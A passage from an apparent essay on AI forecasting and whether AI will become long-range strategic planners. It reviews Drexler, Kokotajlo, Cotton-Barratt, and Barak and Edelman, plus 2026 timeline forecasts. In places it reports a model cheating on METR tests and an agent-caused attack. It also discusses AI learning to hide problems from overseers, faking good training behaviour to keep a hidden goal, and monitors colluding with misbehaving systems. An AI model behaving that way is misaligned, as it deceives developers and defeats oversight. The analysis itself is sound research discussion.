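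It is harder to tell whether current systems have strategic awareness. In the vending simulations, models show it only about power over suppliers and competitors, while Carlsmith's rough test also covers computing power and shutdown. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, doubts that models reliably tell a simulation from a real business. If he is right, they could use the same tactics in a real one. So far, reports from Luna's shop describe an agent that gives too much away. The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence that strategic awareness can guide action in the real world.

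None of these systems has shown that it can carry out a plan over months without help. The best result in a simulated business with short delays is a quarter of what a strong human strategy might earn. The real businesses have run for months while people watched and stepped in, and they are still losing money. Cotra had given AI a 20 percent chance of organizing a 100-guest wedding by the end of the year. Such a wedding takes several months to organize and involves many outside suppliers. In August she judged the task "very clearly far from" done and blamed agents' reliability and judgement.

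The scaffold may explain some of the gap. Better memory raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 63 percent to almost 100, and Luna recommended dismissal after being told to look up its own policy. A scaffold could give such reminders every week. But Kirgis and colleagues had already built regular criticism into theirs, and after the pilot runs they had Fable 5 revise it to prevent the failures they had seen. The agents still kept going in the same direction after reading repeated rejections.

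## What the world looks like before strategic planners

Between 2019 and 2023, several people described a world in which AI is very capable but doesn't plan far ahead. Some of their reasons were that nobody might need AI to plan that far, or that agents might keep losing track of what they were doing. Others were that there might be a limit to what a model could learn from text written by people, or that intelligence might help less with long-range strategy than with shorter work. These reasons have different implications for how long people will keep control of strategy and how safe they will be in the meantime.

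### Services instead of a mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a mind that pursues goals. That picture began as a simplified model of human decision-makers, and he thought it a poor guide to what AI developers make. Researchers choose a problem, specify what counts as a good solution, and use a lot of computation to find a program that produces one. Drexler called such a program a service. It does a particular kind of task, such as translating a contract or checking the design of a bridge, with limited resources and time.

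Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, explained how such services could add up to something as powerful as AGI:

1. AI systems come out of research and development.
2. Research and development consists of tasks, so AI services can take them over one by one.
3. Faster research produces better services, including better services for doing research.
4. Eventually there are services for nearly every task people do, including the task of developing a new service.

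Drexler regarded a collection of AI programs as generally intelligent if it can produce whatever program is missing, so no single program has to be general. *Reframing superintelligence* describes the automation of program development as incremental but potentially thorough.

Such services could supply agents, among other products, but progress doesn't depend on agents. Drexler's picture therefore doesn't imply that strategic planners are hard to build. They might be feasible for years while almost everyone uses something else. A collection of services that can develop any program on request could presumably develop a planner.

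Critics doubted that people would be content with services. A design service is enough for someone who wants a bridge, but someone who wants more money would like an agent that earns it with little supervision. Andon Labs gave Luna almost exactly that instruction. Drexler called his framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The prescriptive part matters here because demand alone won't stop people from buying agents.

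Four years later he thought the framework fitted reality well, although he had not expected anything like language models. One model can now both translate the contract and criticize the bridge, so the limits apply to each task rather than to the program that does it.

### A history of 2026 written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He guessed what would happen in 2022, then guessed what would happen in each later year by assuming his earlier guesses were right.

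In Kokotajlo's story, AI doesn't plan far ahead because it can't stay on track. Each pass through a language model is like a snap judgment, so longer thinking requires software that chains many passes together, with each one leaving notes for the next. Kokotajlo called this software a "bureaucracy", and it is much like today's scaffolds. If a user asks for a USB stick, one part of the bureaucracy interprets the request and another compares prices and buys one. By the story's 2024, bureaucracies do some impressive things, but their notes drift into nonsense, and nobody can get them to do most tasks adequately every time.

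In 2025 developers train whole bureaucracies by reinforcement learning, starting with the board game Diplomacy. In 2026 this finally produces useful assistants. The stock market soars and some workers lose their jobs, but the world economy grows no faster than before.

None of the problems in the story require an AI with a plan of its own. The AIs make stupid mistakes rather than cunning ones. For example, a company rewards its chatbot for long conversations, the chatbot starts stalling, and the company notices and changes the reward. The serious harm comes from people in governments, campaigns and technology companies, who train models to persuade and censor. By 2026, the internet has split into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin.

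### Cheap experts who make mistakes

Language models learn to reproduce what people write. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, argued in 2023 that they should therefore improve quickly until they are about as good as people and then slow down. A model that has learned to imitate doctors perfectly gives the advice a doctor would, and more imitation won't improve it. To surpass people, developers would have to train models directly on tasks with a clear measure of success, or give them scaffolds that let them think for longer.

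He compared the models of 2023 to a vast workforce of experts who are fast and very cheap but slightly drunk. He estimated that GPT-4 cost about 60 cents for as much text as a person could type in an hour. He expected such a workforce to take over expert advice and management first, and perhaps software development. He thought research and what he called executive capacity were more important and would be harder to automate. He defined executive capacity as the ability to see how the world should be different and to make and carry out plans to change it. An AI with that ability would be very close to a strategic planner.

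Both kinds of work involve keeping many things in mind, and feedback can be slow. Cotton-Barratt thought that, for some time, people working with AI would do this work much better than AI alone. Researchers and executives also spend much of their time on software and routine management, so they would get more done even if AI helped only with those tasks.

Some readers objected that imitation has no natural limit at human level, because the text that models learn from includes server logs and the output of computer programs, which a model could learn to predict far better than any person. Cotton-Barratt replied that he expected the trend to bend, because the main method of improvement would stop working and others would have to replace it.

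The method did change. In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the large gain from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 came mainly from training in reasoning. He had expected progress with the replacement methods to be somewhat slower, but on METR's software tasks it has been faster since 2024 than before.

### A human chief executive with AI engineers

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, then computer scientists at Harvard, imagined two competing companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI. They doubted that the second company would have much of an advantage.

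They called a goal short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits. Writing a program, designing a bridge and winning a game of chess all count. A strategy to maximize a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can assess it confidently until the company has carried it out. They accepted for the sake of argument that AI able to plan over years will exist, but disputed that it would beat people who have short-term AI to help them. If they are right, strategic planners could be feasible without being much more powerful than the companies and governments around them.

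Barak and Edelman's claim rests on several premises:

- Greater intelligence helps less as the horizon gets longer.
- People can get most of the benefit of a long-term system from short-term parts and from explanations they can check.
- Developers will train powerful AI mainly on short-term objectives.
- Training of that kind won't reliably produce AI with long-term goals.

### Whether strategy rewards intelligence less

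The argument for the first premise begins with the weather. A supercomputer easily beats a simple rule at forecasting tomorrow's temperature, but for a date three months away neither does much better than the seasonal average. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting information grow exponentially. If they double at a steady rate, then

useful forecast length = doubling time × log₂(tolerable error ÷ starting error).

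Suppose, for illustration, that a forecast's errors double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and measurements a million times more accurate by only about 40. Barak and Edelman think markets and politics are similar, so an elaborate ten-year strategy of moves and countermoves would soon be useless.

A commenter called Vanessa replied that this applies best to systems that keep returning to the same range of states, as the weather does. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling into such a range, which leaves something to plan for. Barak answered that simple rules can capture such trends, and that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise.

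A planner also doesn't need to predict everything. A general who can't foresee the course of a war still benefits from more fuel and allies. Money, computing power and influence are useful in most possible futures, so uncertainty gives a planner a reason to gather them. This weakens the weather analogy for the kind of strategy that worries Carlsmith, though it doesn't show how much extra intelligence would help.

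Barak and Edelman's other evidence comes from tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 employees or more | 0.85 | 1,926 |
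| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Heads of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1 percent of scores.

This is weak evidence, because companies choose leaders for many qualities at once. Imagine that 16 unrelated qualities matter equally, that intelligence is one of them, and that only the best person in a thousand overall becomes a chief executive. The average chief executive would then score

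3.37 ÷ √16 ≈ 0.84

standard deviations above the mean on intelligence, almost exactly the Swedish figure for large companies. Yet in this example every extra point of intelligence helps. An AI that matched the typical chief executive on the other 15 qualities and was ten standard deviations above the mean on intelligence would have an overall score of 5.7, compared with 3.4 for the typical chief executive. That assumes the benefits don't tail off, which is the point in dispute, but the table can't settle it. If anything, the table suggests that intelligence helps, because the heads of larger companies score higher.

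Edelman conceded that the data on chief executives might be the weakest part of the essay. He added that even if a cleverer chief executive would do better, short-term AI might be able to supply the extra cleverness.

In the vending-machine simulations, better strategies still earn much more. But the simulated market is far simpler than a real one, and no model has yet earned as much as a strong human strategy is estimated to earn, so we can't tell from these results whether ability beyond the human level would earn more.

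Barak and Edelman also doubted that superior intelligence would make AI much better at manipulating people, and pointed out that a clever person still struggles to get a bone away from a dog. A reader replied that a person is much better at it than another dog would be.

### Whether people can check the plan

A company might benefit from AI that plans for the long term without handing over control, if the AI can explain its advice. Barak and Edelman's example is a recommendation to sell a product at a loss to gain market share. The directors can understand the reason and check whether market share rises. But if a strategy could be justified only by a huge tree of possible moves, as a queen sacrifice in chess sometimes is, they would have to trust an AI chief executive blindly.

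Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which physicists took centuries to arrive at. Barak and Edelman also hoped that researchers could extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system, but Edelman later agreed that this would probably be extremely hard.

Checking works less well when there is too much to read. One reader estimated that Jeff Bezos could read perhaps a thousand pages of reports a day if he did nothing else, and that an AI running Amazon could take in about 30 million times as much information. It might notice that two distant departments were solving the same problem, or find patterns in the behaviour of millions of customers that any summary would leave out. If short-term AI systems do all this analysis and leave the chief executive with only one sensible choice, she is no longer making the decision,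 and the systems together form a long-term planner.

Several programs working together could count as a single planner under Carlsmith's definition. Chess suggests that the human members of a human-AI team may eventually stop being useful. In the 1990s and 2000s, people working with chess programs beat the programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human players no longer add anything.

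People may stay in charge even after AIs become more skilled at leading, because voters and directors choose leaders partly on whether they believe those leaders share their interests. Barak thinks an AI would have to be far better than a human candidate to overcome their suspicion. Vanessa replied that an AI could have a person act as its front, and that plenty of people would volunteer if it made them rich.

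### Whether short-term training stays short-term

Barak and Edelman thought developers would train AI mainly on short tasks because long ones give little feedback. They also expected the resulting AI to keep to short-term goals, and used GPT-3 as an example. If GPT-3 tried to maximize its total score over a long text, it could write "blah" over and over. The first few repetitions would score badly, but after about ten, each further "blah" would be easy to predict and would score well. GPT-3 doesn't do this because it was trained to predict the next word in text that people had written.

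A reply to the essay describes how long-term goals could appear anyway. Suppose a company trains an AI programmer on results, such as how many complaints arrive in the first hour after a release. The AI may learn to hide complaints. Weeks later the company finds out, marks the episode as bad behaviour and trains on it. The AI might then learn to be honest, or it might learn to hide problems so well that nobody finds them for months. Each correction can lengthen the period over which the AI benefits from deception. The commenter's "wild guess" was a 40 percent chance that this would become a significant problem.

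The other possibility is that an AI acquires some long-term goal by accident and then does well in training so that developers won't change it. Its behaviour would look the same as that of an AI whose only goal is a good score. The commenter gave a 25 percent chance that this becomes a serious problem that simple measures don't fix.

Edelman thought companies would notice tampering because it would hurt their profits, as a dishonest employee does. Another commenter replied that the cheapest response is to train away visible failures, even if the underlying problem remains, and compared this to overusing antibiotics.

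Part of the first story has already happened, for instance when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests. There is much less evidence for the later part, in which correction teaches an AI to deceive over longer periods. Developers have also moved somewhat away from the training Barak and Edelman had in mind. Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had had little success outside games, but it now accounts for much of the progress in coding and mathematics. The training tasks still take hours or days rather than years, so their premise about training is weaker than it was but not yet false.

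### Whether such a world is safer

While capable AI exists but strategic planners don't, people have time to prepare and can use the AI to help. Carlsmith expects systems that fall short of his APS definition to help manage the ones that meet it. Barak and Edelman suggest using short-term AI to write provably secure software, detect misinformation and monitor other AI systems. These measures would also help against human criminals, so they would be worth taking even if dangerous planners never arrived. AI could also speed up AI safety research, provided people can judge the quality of the results.

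Cotton-Barratt pointed out another advantage of agents that get their goals from a scaffold. The goal is written in words, and the agent writes out its plans and notes, so people can read all of these and edit the goal. He was more worried about agents that developers select purely for success, because their goals may be impossible to read. Companies have built agents by combining scaffolds with heavy training on results, which makes the written plans less trustworthy than he hoped.

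But people can supply whatever planning the AI lacks. They spent years on the planning and intelligence work behind Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the program carried out the attack. An intelligence agency could work the same way with an AI that is far better than any human at hacking and persuasion. Its officers would decide whom to attack, when to wait and how to respond if someone noticed, and they would use the AI to gain control of other governments. If they succeeded and couldn't be removed, nearly everyone else would lose power as completely as if an AI had taken it. This could happen as soon as the AI's skills are good enough, which may be years before it can do the planning itself.

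Whether people or AI systems do the planning matters for preventing the disaster, even if the officers and the AI together have all three of Carlsmith's properties and the case is therefore a version of his argument. Police and courts know how to deal with people, and conspirators have to communicate, which leaves traces. A small group can also direct only so many AI systems at once. This limit is an advantage of a world without strategic planners, because independent planners could be copied without needing more people to direct them.

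Another objection is that all powerful technologies are dangerous in the wrong hands. AI is unusual because the same system could help with hacking, propaganda and weapons research, and because copying it costs almost nothing.

Dependence on AI is a slower danger, because if AI systems become better than people at short tasks, people will need AI to catch AI that misbehaves. The long reply to Barak and Edelman warns that the defending systems may join the misbehaving ones if they have the same hidden faults. It also disputes Barak and Edelman's preference for spending on security, arguing that cybersecurity in 2022 already received 100 to 1,000 times as much money as research on aligning AI with human intentions.

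Accidents don't require long plans either, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A similar mistake in a hospital network or an electricity grid could kill people before anyone worked out what goal the agents were pursuing.

A world without strategic planners is safer from AI that patiently gathers power for its own ends, but people could still destroy it with plans of their own. The value of the extra time depends on whether defenders can use AI as well as attackers can. Defenders have the best chance in software, where a program can sometimes prove that code is secure. Their chances are worse in biology, because there is no comparable way to prove that a country is ready for an engineered disease. More time could even make the arrival of strategic planners more abrupt, if developers keep improving the skills that a future planner could draw on.

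### What happened between 2023 and 2026

Kokotajlo's story is specific enough to grade against what happened. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post, jokes that he got everything right and then lists exceptions. Collier (2026) went through the story with him year by year in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table is based mainly on their conversation, so much of the grading is by Kokotajlo himself and a sympathetic interviewer.

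| Prediction made in 2021 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and bureaucracies turn models into agents | Written reasoning and scaffolds became standard | Right |
| Revenue covers training costs within about a year by 2023 | OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $2 billion by the end of 2023 | Right |
| No substantially bigger models in 2024 | Developers paid more attention to efficiency but trained some bigger models | Mostly wrong |
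| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | The factories were late and the shortage got worse | Wrong |
| AI matches Diplomacy experts in 2025, and games teach it to act | Cicero played well in 2022, but agents learned from coding, mathematics and web research | Right about agents, wrong about the route |
| AI assistants become useful in 2026 | They did | Right |
| AI propaganda divides the internet by 2026 | It didn't, as far as anyone can tell | Probably wrong |

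The failed prediction about propaganda is the most interesting, because it was about what people would do with AI rather than what AI could do. Kokotajlo told Collier that he is still very unsure how large the effect has been, since the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. Collier thinks AI can be highly persuasive in some settings, but that people's core political beliefs are hard to shift. Both thought that training a model to influence people would require measuring whether it had worked, which is hard to do quickly, so slow feedback seems to have held back AI propaganda as well as strategic planners.

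The economy looks roughly as Kokotajlo described it, with heavy use of AI and modest results. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent. Among American firms overall, AI use rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads (reported by MIT Sloan, September 2026). Writing code was evidently not the only constraint on releases, and writing more of it doesn't help without demand for the product.

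Some workers have lost out, as he also predicted. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than among their peers.

Cotton-Barratt was right that mixed teams would come before full automation, but AI has taken on jobs in a different order than he expected. Automation has gone furthest in software, which he had listed with a "perhaps". Luna's staff schedules and Mona's empty display case suggest that routine management is harder. His cost estimate was also too low for agents. If Luna's model fees were about $20,000 over five months, running it day and night cost roughly $5.50 an hour, nine times his figure for GPT-4.

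Barak and Edelman's main prediction, that AI would be more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, has held so far, but for a reason they didn't emphasize. Today's agents run businesses worse than people do, while the essay was about whether much better agents would have an advantage. In 2022 a reader offered to bet Barak on whether AI in 2026 could work mostly on its own for long periods in varied settings. Barak replied that such AI would work in small steps that people could understand, as a self-driving car might cross America by driving from one point to the next. Most agents now do use written plans and notes as they work, though training on final results has become more important than his answer suggests.

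AI companies' own reports give the clearest view of how work is divided between people and AI. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

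These are the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. But they agree with the independent trial by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did all the engineering but chose their research directions badly. AI produces things that someone can check and people decide what is worth producing, much as Barak and Edelman predicted. This division is changing quickly, though. In February 2026, Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research.

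## Forecasts of the date and of the gap

The best-known forecasts of 2026 give dates for AI that replaces software engineers, does office jobs, or passes a particular set of tests. None gives a date for strategic planners, and only some of these milestones would require long-range planning.

### What each forecast dates

The earliest dates are for software and AI research. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the project reported that its dates had become slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster,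 then gave a 60 percent chance of automated coders by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035.

People at the AI companies expect faster progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a roughly 60 percent chance that AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in May.

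Forecasts of broader abilities are mostly later. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's forecasts for AI that beats 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel's median probability that it arrives before 2100 was 80 percent, which implies about a 40 percent chance by 2050. AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers found a median of 2047 for machines that can do every task. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045.

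| Milestone | Median date, unless stated | Must strategic planners already be feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| Most software engineering, start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 (Amodei) | No |
| Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | No |
| Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (OpenAI's target) | No, if people choose the direction |
| AI that builds its successor alone | About 60% by the end of 2028 (Clark) | Not strictly, but it would need research plans lasting months |
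| "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 (Metaculus, July 2026) | No |
| "First general" AI | October 2032 (Metaculus, July 2026) | No |
| 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 (Astral Codex Ten) | Yes, unless strategy is in the other 10 percent |
| Better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 or 2047, if before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Very nearly |
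| Every task | 2047 (AI Impacts, 2023 survey) | Yes |
| Full automation of labour | 2116 (AI Impacts, 2023 survey) | Yes |

Forecasters date the milestones that include running a company years later than the ones that don't. But different people made the two sets of forecasts, so the difference isn't a forecast of the interval between the milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts might well give a late date for the automated coder too. An estimate of the interval has to come from forecasters who dated both milestones or estimated the wait directly.

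### A year of software work

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours when Anthropic released it in February 2026. Getting from 12 hours to 2,000 takes

log₂(2,000 ÷ 12) ≈ 7.4 doublings.

The same model's 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, and getting from there to a working year takes 10.7 doublings.

| Time per doubling | One-year tasks at 50% success | One-year tasks at 80% success |
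|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's estimate since 2024) | Late 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 4 months | Mid-2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | Mid-2030 | Spring 2032 |

Recent evidence fits the middle row best. If GPT-6 Astra could do tasks of about 40 hours, a working week, in September, then horizons had doubled roughly every four months since February. That comparison is rough because the figure for Astra is second-hand and comes from a different set of tasks. Malo and colleagues call their projections from METR's data "an extrapolation, not a forecast", and the same is true of these dates.

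The table shows when AI agents are forecast to have a 50% or 80% chance of finishing a software project that would take one person a year and that a program can check. As in METR's current tests, the agent might never have to wait months to learn whether a decision was right. An agent could therefore pass this test in 2028 and still run a café as badly as Mona did.

A year-long task might also be a set of shorter tasks rather than a harder version of a day-long one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra points out that people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several workers, but nearly always divide a project that takes years. Large software projects may consist of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work.

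Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Dividing the project is the strategic part, and better workers don't make it easier. But she notes that agents keep records far more patiently than people do, so division might work for a surprising share of software projects.

### How the AI Futures model gets a date

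The AI Futures Project projects METR's time horizon from "effective compute" rather than from the calendar date. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. The forecasters project its growth, estimate how the time horizon rises with it, and choose the horizon that an automated coder would need. Their forecast date for the automated coder is when effective compute reaches the level that corresponds to that horizon. In the model, effective compute grows faster once AI helps with research, and slower once companies can't keep increasing their spending and staff at the present rate.

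The forecasters also expect each doubling to be easier than the one before. If the first doubling takes time T and every later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r).

Suppose the first doubling takes four months (T) and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (r, an invented figure). The 10.7 doublings needed to reach an 80% horizon of one year then take 27 months, instead of the 43 they would take at a constant four months each. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, because the times for all further doublings add up to no more than that. Lifland now gives a 90 percent probability that doublings get easier, up from 45 percent in the model published with *AI 2027*.

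Lifland explained why in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast. He expects AI to eventually beat the best person at essentially every task, however long, and at that point no finite horizon would describe it. He also thinks a system that can do a 100-year task already has nearly all the skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one minute to five requires many new skills. General skills such as noticing errors and changing approach help with every step of every long task.

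The host, Daniel Filan, raised a problem with the measure. If only one person in 10,000 can do a task, but she does it in an hour, METR counts it as a one-hour task. An AI that beats nearly everyone at such tasks could still have a horizon below an hour. Lifland agreed that definitions like this matter. He also expects the success rate to fall less steeply with task length as AI improves, but said this might not be happening yet.

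His argument is fairly strong for software but weaker for strategy, because it assumes that an agent can notice its errors equally well however long the task is. Longer plans contain more mistakes that are hard to notice, like Mona's empty display case, whose cost never appeared in the accounts.

### One year or 125 years

In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. He cited "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", so the change reflected his judgment of how close the model seemed to the goal. It removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his estimated rate of one doubling every four months. That is about a third of the year and a half by which his median moved. Kokotajlo and colleagues had also shortened their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

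Lifland's requirement is 125 years. In the discussion below the April update on the AI Futures Project blog, he gave several reasons for his disagreement with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder can be less reliable, and he counts time differently when many people work on a project in parallel. He also thinks AI only has to automate tasks that are long enough for its horizon to start growing faster than the length of the tasks it needs to do. Lifland says he doesn't fully understand this last argument.

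Estimates of what an automated coder has to do differ 125-fold, but in the model this moves the date by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029, because the model assumes that doublings get easier. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, it would move the date by 31 months, so the disagreement matters much more if that assumption is wrong.

A commenter objected that the milestone is ambiguous because no company will ever face the choice it describes. Firing every human engineer could be a disaster, a setback or a sensible way to save money, and a company might take years to move from the first of these situations to the last. One of the forecasters accepted the criticism but replied that every alternative they had considered seemed worse.

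### Dates from faster coding and from revenue

Because the required horizon is so uncertain, the AI Futures Project added two other methods in August. The one it prefers uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)).

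Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 21 months, or roughly May 2028. Using the full model's required uplift of 32 would add less than four months.

The present uplift matters more, and it is poorly known. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 in April. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 moves the date to the spring of 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to the autumn of 2027. Much of the evidence for the doubling time also comes from the staff surveys. Their estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months before the forecasters' adjustment for an unusually strong model.

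The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The forecasters extend that relationship to the revenue they expect a company with an automated coder to have. They assume growth will slow from Anthropic's recent tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold, because revenue also depends on prices and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

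All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. But the forecasters admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards the answers they already held, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he chose his inputs for that method. The methods also share the same projection of effective compute, so a shortage of chips would delay all three dates. Halstead thought the model was too confident, and lowered its probability of an automated coder by 2030 from 70 percent to 60 percent.

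Since August, the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically possible. The forecasts are therefore closer to estimates of when systems will become feasible than to predictions of what companies will build.

### What Metaculus measures

Metaculus has separate questions for "weakly general" and "first general" AI, and people often treat the gap between the two predicted dates as a forecast of how long AI will take to go from narrow skill to full generality.

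| When | Weakly general | First general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the superforecasters' tournament of 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 5 years 3 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |

Neither question requires a system to make a long plan. For the weakly general question, a single system has to pass a modest Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. The other question is harder. Its copy on another forecasting site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges actively try to expose the machine, do well on a broad exam and on programming problems, and assemble a model car. Part of the difference between the two dates therefore reflects how soon forecasters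 expect robots to manage physical assembly.

The gap between the two forecast dates shrank in the last year because the date for the easier milestone moved 16 months later, while the date for the harder one barely changed. Forecasters may have pushed the easier date back because they realized that nobody is in a hurry to run a single system through all four of the required tests. Whatever the reason, the smaller gap isn't evidence that the harder abilities are getting closer.

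The uncertainty about each date is also much larger than the difference between the two dates. In August 2025, the middle half of the probability in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) ran from January 2026 to June 2030. In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), it ran from November 2027 to December 2041.

In an older set of forecasts on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the median dates for weakly general AI and the first general AI were October 2027 and July 2032, 57 months apart. Metaculus also asked directly about the wait from weakly general AI to superintelligence, and users expected it to be only 42 months. If a superintelligent system would pass the "first general" tests, the wait for those tests can't be longer than 42 months. But as with Good Judgment's medians, the answers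 may have come from different people.

### Tasks and jobs

The largest gap of all is in AI Impacts' surveys, between the forecast dates for AI doing every task and AI doing every job. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues report that the date for tasks moved 13 years closer between the two surveys, and the date for jobs moved 48 years closer.

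They explain the difference by saying that full automation of labour requires companies to adopt the machines. The survey's wording doesn't support this, because it asks when machines could be built to do any occupation and tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Read literally, the two questions are almost the same, since a job consists of tasks.

The respondents may have been inconsistent, or they may have reasonably thought of a job as more than a list of tasks. Luna, for example, can do a shopkeeper's tasks but can't coordinate them. If that was their reason, the survey is evidence that AI researchers expect coordination to be hard. It is poor evidence for a gap of 69 years, because rewording a question without changing the definition can move the answers by ten to 15 years.

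### Forecasts of the wait itself

Kokotajlo's view in early 2024 comes closest to a forecast of the interval. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at everything except long tasks that require an agent to correct its own mistakes. Developers had done little training on such tasks, and he thought a few orders of magnitude more might be enough. His median for AGI was 2027, so he expected an interval of about three years. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar diagnosis but a later date. It describes AI as already "smart" enough for most knowledge work but too confused and unreliable as an agent to do it.

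Several forecasters have also estimated the wait between later milestones:

| From | To | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Superintelligence | 1 year with Kokotajlo's inputs, 1.75 years with one of Lifland's |
| AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | AI smarter than top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields | 50% chance of less than 4 years (Astral Codex Ten) |
| AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | AI that people could no longer stop if it wanted to eliminate them | 50% chance of less than 10 years (Astral Codex Ten) |

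A superintelligent system could plan strategically, so Kokotajlo's figures imply that strategic planners will be feasible in 2029, about a year after the automated coder. His wait in the table differs from Lifland's only because they give different estimates of how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions.

The wait between automated coding and strategic planners is also likely to be shorter the earlier it begins. Lifland points out that if developers automate coding within a year, the job will have needed less computing power and fewer new ideas than many people thought. The next steps would probably need less too. Adding a median wait to an early date for automated coding will therefore tend to put strategic planners too late.

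### Whether AI could shorten the wait

Cotra points out that coding models could speed up AI research. If AI multiplied today's pace by m, work that would otherwise take G years would take G ÷ m years, so twelve years of research would take three if AI made it four times faster.

AI rarely speeds up all of the work, however. If it speeds up only a share s, the total is

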